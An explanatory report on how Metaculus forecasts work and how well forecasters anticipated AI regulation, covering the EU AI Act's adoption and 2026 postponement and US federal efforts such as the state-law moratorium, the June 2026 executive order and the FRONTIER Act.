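# Metaculus forecasts on AI regulation, treaties and pauses in frontier AI development

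## What does a Metaculus estimate mean, and how is it made?

Metaculus is a public forecasting website where users answer questions about the future with probabilities or dates. The site combines their answers into a running estimate for each question and scores everyone who took part once the outcome is clear. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started it. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other disruptive technologies. AI is one of the site's main subjects, and some of its AI questions are political, including how the EU's AI Act will fare, whether the US Congress will pass an AI law, whether the United States and China will reach an agreement, and whether anyone will pause or limit work on frontier AI (the most capable general models of the day).

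Anyone can sign up and forecast, according to *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus' introduction to its method. The forecasters are therefore self-selected, a mix of hobbyists and people with long and very good records. Metaculus stresses that it is not a prediction market. On a market such as Kalshi, traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens, and the share price serves as the probability. Metaculus asks each user for a probability directly, and nobody stakes money, though some tournaments pay cash prizes to the most accurate forecasters. So a user who thinks an estimate is badly wrong can't shift it by betting heavily, and gets one forecast like everyone else.

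### From draft to resolution

Any logged-in user can propose a question on Metaculus. Moderators pick from the proposals and help edit them. Most of the editing goes into the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the outcome. For a hypothetical question on whether the United States will license AI developers, the criteria would need to specify a deadline, whether "pass a law" means votes in both houses or the president's signature, and whether compulsory registration counts as a licence. Metaculus compares the criteria to a legal contract, and they override the background text above them if the two conflict. An estimate therefore applies to the criteria, which can differ from what the headline suggests, as forecasters found on one question about US federal law.

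Metaculus hides the combined estimate for a while after a question opens, so that the first few guesses don't anchor the rest. Users set a slider anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%, and each forecast stands until the user changes or withdraws it. Forecasting stops at the closing date, and an administrator then resolves the question, usually as Yes or No. The administrator can also resolve it as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, or "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, for example if Congress created a permit scheme that the criteria neither included nor ruled out. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

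While the question is open, the page shows the community prediction. For a yes/no question, this is the median of users' forecasts, with recent forecasts counting for more. Suppose five people have answered the licensing question with forecasts of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 8%, from oldest to newest. The plain median is 20%. To find a weighted median, suppose the forecasts have weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are made up for this example and total 15. The weighted median is the forecast at which the sum of the weights, added from the lowest forecast upward, passes half the total, or 7.5. The 8% forecast contributes 5 and the 10% forecast brings the sum to 9, so the estimate is 10%. Neither median would change if the oldest forecast were 99% instead of 40%. A median is useful because it reflects a general change of opinion without being thrown off by one extreme forecast.

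People also cite unweighted medians, which are slow to reflect news because a forecast from two years ago counts as much as yesterday's. Metaculus excludes bots (automated forecasters, most of which run on large language models) from its combined figures by default, and a display that counts them is labelled "Include Bots". An unweighted median that includes bots can differ noticeably from the community prediction for the same question on the same day, even if nobody has changed their mind.

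The licensing question is a yes/no question. A date question would ask when Congress will pass such a law, and each forecaster would spread probability over a range of dates. The page shows the median date and the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the range has an open end, forecasters can also put probability on "later than this", and that share can be large for a law that may never pass. A median of March 2031 means only that half the probability falls before then.

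Metaculus can also ask the same question about several years in what it calls a question group, for example whether the law will pass before 2027, before 2028 and before 2030. Each year is a separate question with its own median. Users can answer for one year and skip the others, and the medians don't have to be consistent with each other. A small difference between the medians for two years may arise because different users answered the two questions.

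Conditional questions come in pairs. One asks for the chance of the law if the United States and China sign an AI agreement, and the other asks for its chance if they don't. Once the outcome of the condition is known, Metaculus annuals the question whose condition wasn't met, so only one forecast in each pair can be tested. The gap between the two forecasts may reflect a shared cause, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of the agreement. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from elections: a bad economy may bring the opposition to power and then continue under the new government, which didn't cause it. Similarly, an AI accident that frightened both governments into an agreement might well frighten Congress into passing a law.

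### What a score measures

Metaculus has several scores. The one that matters for checking settled questions is the baseline score, which compares a forecast with an even spread over the possible outcomes. For a yes/no question it is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* arrives at this by taking the logarithm of p, subtracting the logarithm of one half, and rescaling so that a perfect forecast earns 100. A forecast of 50% earns 0. The site's worked values agree with the formula: Metaculus lists +68 for an 80% forecast on an event that happens and −132 if it does not, and the formula gives 67.8 and −132.2.

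| Probability given to Yes | Score if Yes | Score if No |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −564 | +98.6 |
| 3% | −406 | +95.6 |
| 10% | −232 | +84.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 62% | +31 | −40 |
| 80% | +68 | −132 |

A forecast of 62% on an event that happens scores about 31, because the base-2 logarithm of 0.62 is about −0.69. A forecast of 1% on an event that does not happen scores about 98.6, because the forecast probability of No was 99%.

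The second score is three times the first, but that doesn't mean the second forecaster was three times as good. The baseline is a 50% forecast, and nobody thinks a global treaty on AI within the year is that likely. Anyone who knows that most proposed treaties fail can score in the nineties on those that do by giving each one a very low probability. A high average on questions that nearly all resolved No therefore mostly reflects the choice of questions. The table also shows that when a question resolves No, a forecast of 1% scores only three points more than a forecast of 3%, so a single result does little to show which was better. If one of ten unlikely proposals succeeds, a forecaster who gave all ten a 10% chance averages about 53 without knowing which one would succeed. For comparison, the median baseline score on yes/no questions across Metaculus was 17 as of November 2023.

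The scores in the table are for a single moment, but Metaculus averages the score over the whole period for which the question was due to stay open. If the event happens early, the remaining time counts as zero. An 80% forecast made on the first day and left unchanged earns 68 if the event happens at the very end, but only 34 if it happens halfway through. Without this rule, users could game questions that can resolve early only as Yes. However, it also means that two correct and equally confident forecasts can have very different published scores.

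### How accurate is the crowd?

Researchers mostly measure accuracy over many questions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25. Metaculus reports a score of 0.108 for the community prediction on questions that resolved in 2021. A more complex model that weighted users by their track records scored 0.107, only slightly better, and Metaculus retired it in November 2024. Discussion under *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* cites 0.126 for questions overall, from the site's track-record page.

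*Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* examines yes/no questions on the site up to April 2023. Its conversion table equates a Brier score of 0.09 with being off by 30 percentage points every time, and 0.16 with being off by 40. The community prediction's score falls between the two, so it does about as well as someone who gives roughly two-thirds probability to whatever then happens. That is far better than guessing but far from perfect, and it is an average over all subjects, including easy questions.

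AI may be one of the harder subjects to forecast. In the same discussion, a commenter tries to explain why the site had done worse on AI than on other subjects. Alexander writes that leading forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year, and that in the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, which it did in September. Forecasting technical progress is different from forecasting a parliament's timetable, but regulation tends to follow what the technology does.

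### AI forecasters

Until 2026, the best human forecasters were well ahead of the best bots. In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, bots and a team of ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of top bots trailed the Pros by 20 points per question. In spring 2026, the gap on 99 shared questions was 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval that ran from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to leading by 2.37. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a summer gap of 0.26 points, which could not be distinguished from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten Pros still individually beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

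Bots have also done well in open competition. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that a bot from Preseen, a company he works with, came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, and that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the unfinished summer Cup.

A separate benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced probable parity in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that by October the typical superforecaster scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index, the best AI 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. However, the superforecasters gave their answers in 2024, and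 to different questions from the AI systems. Good Judgment objects to this in *Not So Fast*. It has an interest in the dispute because superforecasters are its business, but the institute also concedes that the comparison grows less reliable with time. FutureEval is the better evidence here because both sides answered the same questions in the same months.

How much it matters that many of a question's forecasters are bots depends a great deal on which bots they are. The 0.26-point gap is for a team of the ten best bots. When Wilson pooled all 274, the team fell 12 points behind the Pros. Adding forecasters to a crowd helps when their errors differ and cancel out, and bots' errors may not differ much. For its spring comparison of models, Metaculus ran 65 bots of its own on the same prompt, which includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world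 usually changes slowly. That advice is sensible in general, but if it is too strong for a fast-moving subject, all 65 bots will lean too far toward No, and the error would show on questions about new laws and treaties.

Bots can also copy the crowd's forecast. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that, after correcting for the 527 forecasters tested, no ForecastBench entrant had demonstrably beaten the market price it received with the question. A bot that starts from the crowd's figure and stays near it adds to the count but contributes very little information. Excluding bots doesn't fully separate humans from AI either, since top human forecasters already use AI for research, as de Neufville notes.

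### Reading a stored page

The community prediction changes over time, so evidence about past estimates comes largely from captures, which are stored copies of question pages. A capture is dated by when the page was stored, and the estimate it shows can be from that date or earlier. A single table can also involve several dates. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch took its Metaculus probabilities from a snapshot of August 11 and checked on August 19 which questions had resolved. It dated each resolution by when Metaculus recorded it, which can be later than the event.

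Some saved copies of Metaculus pages show no estimate. One page on the summer Cup lists 19 forecasters and has a note that the estimate will appear the following week. Question pages also show estimates for related questions in the margin, and these may be older than the estimates on those questions' own pages. If the two differ, the related question's own page is the better source.

A Metaculus estimate is less certain when it comes from few forecasters. If 30 independent forecasts are drawn at random from a large crowd, the 95% confidence interval for the crowd's median runs from the 10th-lowest forecast to the 21st-lowest. If those two forecasts are 3% and 12%, a different 30 people could easily have produced a median of 4% or 10%. Real forecasters are not drawn at random, and they can see the current estimate when they answer, so the true uncertainty is hard to state and probably larger.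 With a few dozen forecasters, a move from 5% to 8% may reflect news, or only two or three people updating their forecasts.

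## How well did forecasters anticipate the EU AI Act and its timetable?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk (such as some used in medical devices), and has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, in which national governments vote, had to agree on a text. They reached a political deal in December 2023, and the Council gave its final approval on 21 May 2024. The obligations take effect in stages, and in 2026 the EU postponed some of them.

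Metaculus forecasters correctly predicted that the EU AI Act would pass, but most surviving estimates come from late in the process, when the outcome was fairly clear. There is little to score for the years after 2024.

### The date of adoption

The main question on the Act was Schoenegger's *When will the EU pass the AI Act?* (2021). It opened on 21 December 2021 and attracted 55 forecasters. The final community prediction was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Act passed.

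Nine days is very close for a law that took three years, but how impressive it is depends on when forecasters settled on that date. The page, as captured in October 2025, shows only the last median. When the question opened, neither the Council nor the Parliament had a position on the proposal. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a legal analysis from July 2021, described the proposal as the first stage in "a potentially long law-making process". A median of May 2024 when the question opened would have been a remarkable forecast, 29 months ahead. Metaculus set 23 December 2021 as the moment for its "spot" score, which judges a forecast at a single instant. The median on that day would be the best evidence of foresight, but the capture doesn't include it.

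Forecasters could narrow the range of likely dates as the Act advanced. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and the Parliament confirmed its own in June 2023, according to *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024), and the two then negotiated with the Commission's help. By early 2024 the date was easy to predict. The law firm Bird & Bird explained in *Technical efforts underway to push AI Act across the finish line* that the institutions needed a final draft by early February at the latest, so that the Parliament and the Council could both adopt it before the European elections in June. After the Parliament voted in March, only the Council's approval remained, and forecasters could predict late May from little more than the calendar.

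Forecasting was much harder in November 2023. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, was closely involved in the talks. He put the chance of finishing before the elections at 50-50 and thought a failure would delay the Act until early 2025, according to IAPP (2023), an association of privacy professionals. The negotiators had just met for about 18 hours and still disagreed on more than 100 lines of text. Zenner considered the next meeting, on 6 December, an important deadline because translators and lawyers would need the remaining time. *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), published on 27 November, was also pessimistic. But the negotiators reached a deal in December, after three days of talks.

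A median date is a poor summary of a situation like that one. Suppose forecasters had put 55% on adoption in spring 2024 and 45% on early 2025. The median would have fallen near the end of the spring window, close to the true date. Swapping the two figures, a shift of ten percentage points, would have moved it to early 2025, more than half a year later. A median of May 2024 would also not have shown that forecasters thought a long delay almost as likely. Readers would therefore need the 25th and 75th percentiles to judge even a good estimate from November 2023.

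When errors are measured in days, the definition of "pass" also matters. The Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, the Council approved it in May, the EU published it in July, and it entered into force on 1 August. Metaculus used the date of the Council's vote. A forecaster who predicted every date correctly but took "pass" to mean publication would have been off by about seven weeks, much more than the nine days.

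### The Parliament's vote and the foundation-model rules

Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) covered an earlier step in the process. The question opened on 3 June 2023 and concerned a vote before 16 June. The community prediction from 33 forecasters was 62%, with a range of 58% to 70%. The Parliament endorsed the mandate, and the question resolved Yes.

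For an event due within two weeks, 62% is a cautious forecast. The community's baseline score was 36.6, somewhat more than the 31 that a steady 62% would have earned, so the estimate must have been higher at some point. If 62% was the last value, forecasters became slightly less confident as the vote approached, which was the wrong direction. The community's peer score, which compares a forecast with those of other participants, was only 0.7, so the median did about as well as a typical participant. One question resolving Yes is weak evidence of forecasting skill.

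The next question, Beck, Aldred and Morrison's *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (2023), was about the Act's content. Foundation models are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and the final Act covers them as general-purpose AI models. The question opened in October 2023 as part of a series that Metaculus ran with the Effective Institutions Project, a group that studies how to improve the decisions of important institutions. It had 92 forecasters and a final forecast of 99%, and it resolved Yes on 12 July 2024.

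The 99% comes from seven months after the political deal, when the rules were already in the agreed text and only formalities remained. The outcome had been in real doubt while the question was open. At the end of October, the negotiators seemed to have settled on what Zenner described as a "two-tiered approach", in which most foundation models would have very basic obligations. Then, in November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models. Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, warned at the time that the sudden resistance could jeopardise the whole Act. The three governments lost on the main point but, according to Bird & Bird, still declined to endorse the deal officially before the winter holiday.

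A high estimate in mid-November would therefore be much stronger evidence of foresight than 99% the following July. If forecasters had stayed at 90% through the dispute, they would have judged correctly that the objections wouldn't remove the rules, whereas a drop to 40% with a recovery only after the deal would mean they were following the news. The capture doesn't show the November estimate, so it is consistent with both possibilities.

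Even if the published score were available, it wouldn't settle this alone. The question was due to stay open until the end of 2025 but resolved about a third of the way through. Metaculus scores the remaining time as zero, so someone who forecast 99% throughout would have earned a baseline score of only about 33, less than the 36.6 for the less confident forecast on the Parliament's vote.

Metaculus also asked forecasters a conditional question about whether EU rules for foundation models would affect the chance of open-source frontier AI by 2028. A saved copy from Metaculus shows 50% but doesn't indicate whether that figure assumes the EU adopts such rules or doesn't. Since the EU did adopt rules, only the forecast that assumes them can be checked against the outcome.

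### Designating models and revising the code

The EU started applying the Act to AI companies in 2025, with bans on certain practices in February and obligations for providers of general-purpose models in August, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Commission's AI Office supervises these models.

The most demanding obligations fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", who have to test the models, manage serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model by a formal decision. Metaculus' *Will the European Commission designate at least one general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* (2025) asked whether the Commission would do so by the end of 2025. The question was open for one day, from 18 to 19 November,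 and the unweighted median of its 85 forecasters, including bots, was 35%.

A 35% chance looks high for a formal decision within six weeks. Some forecasters may have been thinking of models that fall into the group automatically, without any decision by the Commission. The page has no comments explaining the figure, and it was captured before the question resolved, so it doesn't show the outcome. A forecast of 35% would score about +38 if the answer was No and −51 if it was Yes.

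The other question on implementation, Metaculus' *Will the European Commission's AI Office publish a revised draft*, was about the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document that sets out how providers can meet their obligations. The code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The question resolved No with 114 forecasters. The capture from June 2026 shows neither the estimate nor the deadline, so it's unclear whether the No was a surprise. The question had 113 comments, compared with 14 from 92 forecasters on the foundation-model question. Bots probably wrote most of the 113, and if so, the large number of forecasters doesn't indicate much human interest in the code.

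### The 2026 postponement

On 19 November 2025, the day the question about systemic risk closed, the Commission submitted a proposal to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Time is ticking to stop the clock on the EU AI Act*, had already reported in August that companies were uncertain about a possible delay and that a decision would come no earlier than September. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. The Parliament voted on 16 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the Council gave its final approval on 29 June.

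The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first group of high-risk rules were due to apply. It gives practical reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise them. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026), also points to considerable geopolitical pressure on the EU to regulate technology companies less.

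| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Obligations for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as some biometric systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
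| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent | Not in the original Act | 2 December 2026 |

The delay is 16 months for stand-alone systems and a year for those in products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, accordingly gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI, were not delayed. But the amendment slightly changed the status of the code of practice for these models by removing the Commission's power to give a code general validity through a binding act. The stated reason is that these codes have "limited legal effect", meaning that a company that follows one isn't legally presumed to comply with the Act. Providers can still rely on a code that has passed the official assessment.

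Metaculus seems to have had no question on the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules. A partial listing of its AI questions, captured in June 2026, includes benchmark scores, Chinese chips and the chance of an AI-made song entering the Billboard Hot 100, but nothing on the Act. A question could exist elsewhere on the site. If there was none, forecasters missed a good opportunity, because the delay had a fixed deadline, a public record that would settle the answer and months of uncertainty. The 2021 question had already resolved when the Council approved the Act, so the later change to companies' compliance dates did not affect forecasters' scores or the site's record on the Act.

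There is no sign of a Metaculus question on the first enforcement of the Act either. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, access their models and order corrective measures. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. A forecasting question would have to specify whether that counts as enforcement or whether only a formal finding or a fine does, because the probabilities could be very different.

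## What do forecasters expect from the US federal government?

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since 2025 Congress has argued mostly over whether the states may regulate AI, and the White House has acted through executive orders, which a president can issue without Congress and a later president can revoke. Metaculus forecasters gave low odds to a federal AI law in 2025 and were right. They give much higher odds to some laws passing by 2030, but it is too early to check those forecasts.

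### The moratorium on state AI laws

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a large tax and spending bill. One clause, which Hung (2026) quotes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, would have stopped states and local governments from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. The bill went through reconciliation, a budget procedure that avoids a filibuster in the Senate but limits provisions unrelated to the budget. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the clause, and the rest of the bill became law on 4 July.

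Metaculus' *Will the One Big Beautiful Bill Act contain a 5+ year AI moratorium provision* (2025) opened on 30 June, the day before the vote. By September, its 19 forecasters put the probability at 0.1%, the lowest value the site accepts. The outcome was in doubt for only about a day after the question opened, so the forecasts can't show how opinion moved before the vote. The question also covered only this Act, so the 0.1% doesn't apply to later attempts at a moratorium.

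Good Judgment Open, Good Judgment's public forecasting site, asked a similar question before the vote. *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025) opened on 6 June, and its terms were easier to meet because a moratorium of any length counted and Senate passage was enough. The stored copy shows a crowd forecast of 3%, unchanged over the previous month. The copy is undated but probably comes from after the vote, since a steady 3% seems unlikely in June, when the clause had passed one chamber and lawyers still disagreed about whether a budget bill could include it. Without the June forecasts, it is unclear whether forecasters expected the clause to fail.

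By November, Republicans were again circulating similar language, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. An attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill also failed, according to AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, a guide for software buyers. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. State of AI's *Federal vs State AI Regulation* explains that the order directs the Justice Department to challenge these laws in court but doesn't nullify them, and that it spares state rules on child safety, data-centre permits and procurement. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025). The Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by the AI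 company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

Only Congress can clearly override (preempt) state laws, and unless it uses reconciliation, it needs Democratic votes in the Senate to do so. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* therefore argued that any new moratorium on state AI laws would have to come with substantive federal AI rules, though it considered no deal the most likely result. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that combines the two. It would preempt certain state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and require audits of frontier AI developers. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic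 Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

Traders had already become more doubtful about preemption before the draft appeared. On the play-money site Manifold, the market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* fell from 38% in November 2025 to 24% by March 2026, when it had only 13 traders. It fell even though a law preempting only some kinds of state AI rules would count.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2029

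Two Metaculus questions were open both before and after the moratorium's defeat. On the first, forecasters gave Congress a 5% chance in September 2025 of passing a federal bill on AI regulation before 2026, then 2% in October and 1% in November. The second asks whether a law, regulation or executive order will make safety checks on AI models mandatory before 20 January 2029, when the current presidential term ends. Forecasters put the chance at 35% in August and September and 25% in November. These figures come from the margins of other question pages, so they may be slightly out of date.

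The passing of time explains most of the first decline. If a law is equally likely in every month, a 5% chance with four months left becomes about 2.5% with two months left. By the same arithmetic, the safety-checks estimate would have fallen only from 35% to about 33%, so the drop to 25% must have had another cause. The number of forecasters rose only from 104 to 108. People who had already answered may have changed their minds, or a few recent forecasts may have carried a lot of weight.

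Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) asked whether the safety-checks estimate would rise above 35%. The 46 forecasters, including bots, put the chance at 30%, and the question resolved No. The estimate was therefore not above 35% on that date, but the result doesn't show whether it fell or stayed at 35%.

The surviving estimates don't show whether the Senate vote had an immediate effect on either question, because none dates from before July 2025 or from 2026. The closest substitute is RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates*, which also had a deadline at the end of 2025. RAND's site shows users how far the crowd has moved since their last forecast. One user's page in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* implies that the crowd was at about 4% on 1 May, and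 another from the RAND Forecasting Initiative implies that it was already at 1% on 17 July. The shorter time left before the deadline would by itself have lowered the forecast from 4% to a little under 3%. The remaining drop is small, and rounding could account for much of it.

The vote showed that the Senate wouldn't override state laws without offering something in return. That could make a federal deal more likely or prolong the deadlock, so it isn't obvious which way the vote should have moved forecasts.

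Metaculus also asked whether federal reporting requirements for developers of foundation models would survive 2025 if Trump won the 2024 election. President Biden had introduced them in an executive order that Trump repealed at the very start of his term, according to a Lawfare podcast. In November 2025, the estimate on Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting* (2025) was 15%, the unweighted median of 106 forecasters, including bots. The original version of the question, with 43 forecasters, was at 5%. Both figures date from after the repeal. An estimate from before the election would be more interesting, but none survives.

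### A safety statute or executive order in 2026

The most popular US question on Metaculus, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, concerns 2026. On 26 July 2026 it had 820 forecasters, and the estimated probability was 21%. The question is part of an annual contest that Metaculus runs with Alexander's blog. The contest ranks people by the forecasts they had made by a fixed deadline, so many of the 820 may never have updated theirs.

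Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* follows Metaculus's resolution and reproduces the definition of a qualifying statute or order. It must impose at least one new "AI safety requirement" on a private company that develops or deploys AI models. The requirement must aim to prevent material harm from a system's general capabilities or from misuse, and it must apply because the model is highly capable or general-purpose. Examples include compulsory risk assessments, incident reports and limits on deployment. Rules for a particular application or audience don't count, nor do rules on privacy, copyright or federal procurement.

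Manifold's copy of the question started the year at 37% with three traders. In early May the White House said it was studying an order that would have the government vet new models before release. One Manifold trader, apparently a bot, switched from No to Yes in response, arguing that such an order would qualify. The trader also cited the GUARD Act, a Senate bill on chatbots and age verification, but a rule that depends on users' ages doesn't meet the question's definition.

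Trump then cancelled a signing event on 21 May because he disliked the text, and later signed a different version without ceremony, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. In between, many observers thought that lobbying by David Sacks and Elon Musk had killed the order, according to *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. The signed order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

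Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill that came out of the Obernolte–Trahan draft, on 23 July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

| Condition in the Metaculus question | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Becomes law or an order in 2026 | Yes | Still in committee in September |
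| New requirement for private companies | No, participation is voluntary | Yes, including incident reports and transparency reports |
| Aims to prevent harm from general capabilities or misuse | Yes, mainly cyberattacks | Yes, catastrophic risks such as help with weapons or loss of control |
| Applies because of the model's capability or generality | Unclear, since the threshold measures only cyber capabilities | Yes, for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |

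The order fails because its binding directives are for federal agencies and it requires nothing of the companies. The White House said that it was not conducting AI model oversight, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. Forecasters evidently agreed, since a note on the Metaculus page lists "Watered down EO" as a reason for a lower estimate. Another note lists, as a reason for a higher estimate, a June report that the administration had asked OpenAI to stagger a model's release, though that request was not a requirement either.

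The FRONTIER Act would almost certainly count if it became law. One requirement is enough, and every developer of a frontier model would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Someone might object to counting the heavier duties, such as annual audits, because they apply only to developers above certain levels of revenue and spending. Timing could also be disputed, because the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives large developers at least a year to publish a safety framework, so that duty would start after the question's deadline. But Metaculus asks for a law that "introduces" a requirement, which suggests that the president's signature would be enough.

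Real-money traders were also sceptical that Congress would pass an AI safety bill. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*, which required a statute, was at 28% in May. By 3 June, the day after Trump signed the order, it had dropped to 9%, according to ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*. Total trading volume grew by only about $1,000 between the two readings, so it took very little money to move the price.

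The latest Metaculus estimate, 21%, is from July and predates the November midterm elections. Most legislative news after July was bad for a Yes. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, 2026, *US HB9925*). Senate negotiators had a draft that would override state laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus, with Trump still opposed to regulation. Senator John Kennedy, who had his own bill to require an AI "kill switch", told Everett and Gold (2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*) that passing an AI bill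 would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks between the elections and the new Congress.

The new Congress takes over in January 2027, after the question's deadline, so the elections matter more for questions with later deadlines. Members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules, but a bill would still have to survive a presidential veto, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. If there is no qualifying law or order by the start of December, a 21% chance in late July would fall to less than 5% simply because less time remains.

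### Are the criteria too strict?

Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are always "gaming resolution criteria". The 2026 question shows why people complain. Someone who read only the headline could reasonably think it had resolved Yes in June, when the president signed an order on frontier AI security. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation* put the chance of Yes at 15–18%, when the market was at about 35%, mainly because of the exceptions in the rules. Those rules required mandatory licensing or vetting of the most capable models and excluded the government actions most likely to happen.

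Looser wording also causes problems. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* says that some cases, such as an executive order with broad support from both parties, may come down to a subjective decision. The RAND Forecasting Initiative lists what counts and lets its staff settle anything else by the "spirit" of the criteria, so forecasters have to predict the staff's judgement as well as what Congress will do.

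RAND's list prevented a dispute over whether the TAKE IT DOWN Act counts as a federal AI law. The act, which Congress passed in spring 2025, prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. RAND's background text excludes it from this question because it regulates what people publish, not AI systems.

Strict criteria seem better, even though they make the headlines misleading. If the question had asked loosely whether the government would "act on AI safety" in 2026, forecasters would have disagreed about whether the June order counted, and the resolution would have depended on who was judging. The 21% is the chance of a binding requirement that depends on a model's general capabilities, not the chance of federal action on AI safety in general.

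### Cybersecurity rules and later deadlines

In June 2026, 59 Metaculus forecasters gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models. That is four times the July estimate of the chance of an AI safety statute or order in 2026.

Most of the difference comes from the deadline. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models* (2025) asked whether the same law would pass before 2026, and in November 2025 its estimate was 15%, based on 105 forecasters, including bots. The later deadline gives Congress four more years to act, including time under a new president from 2029.

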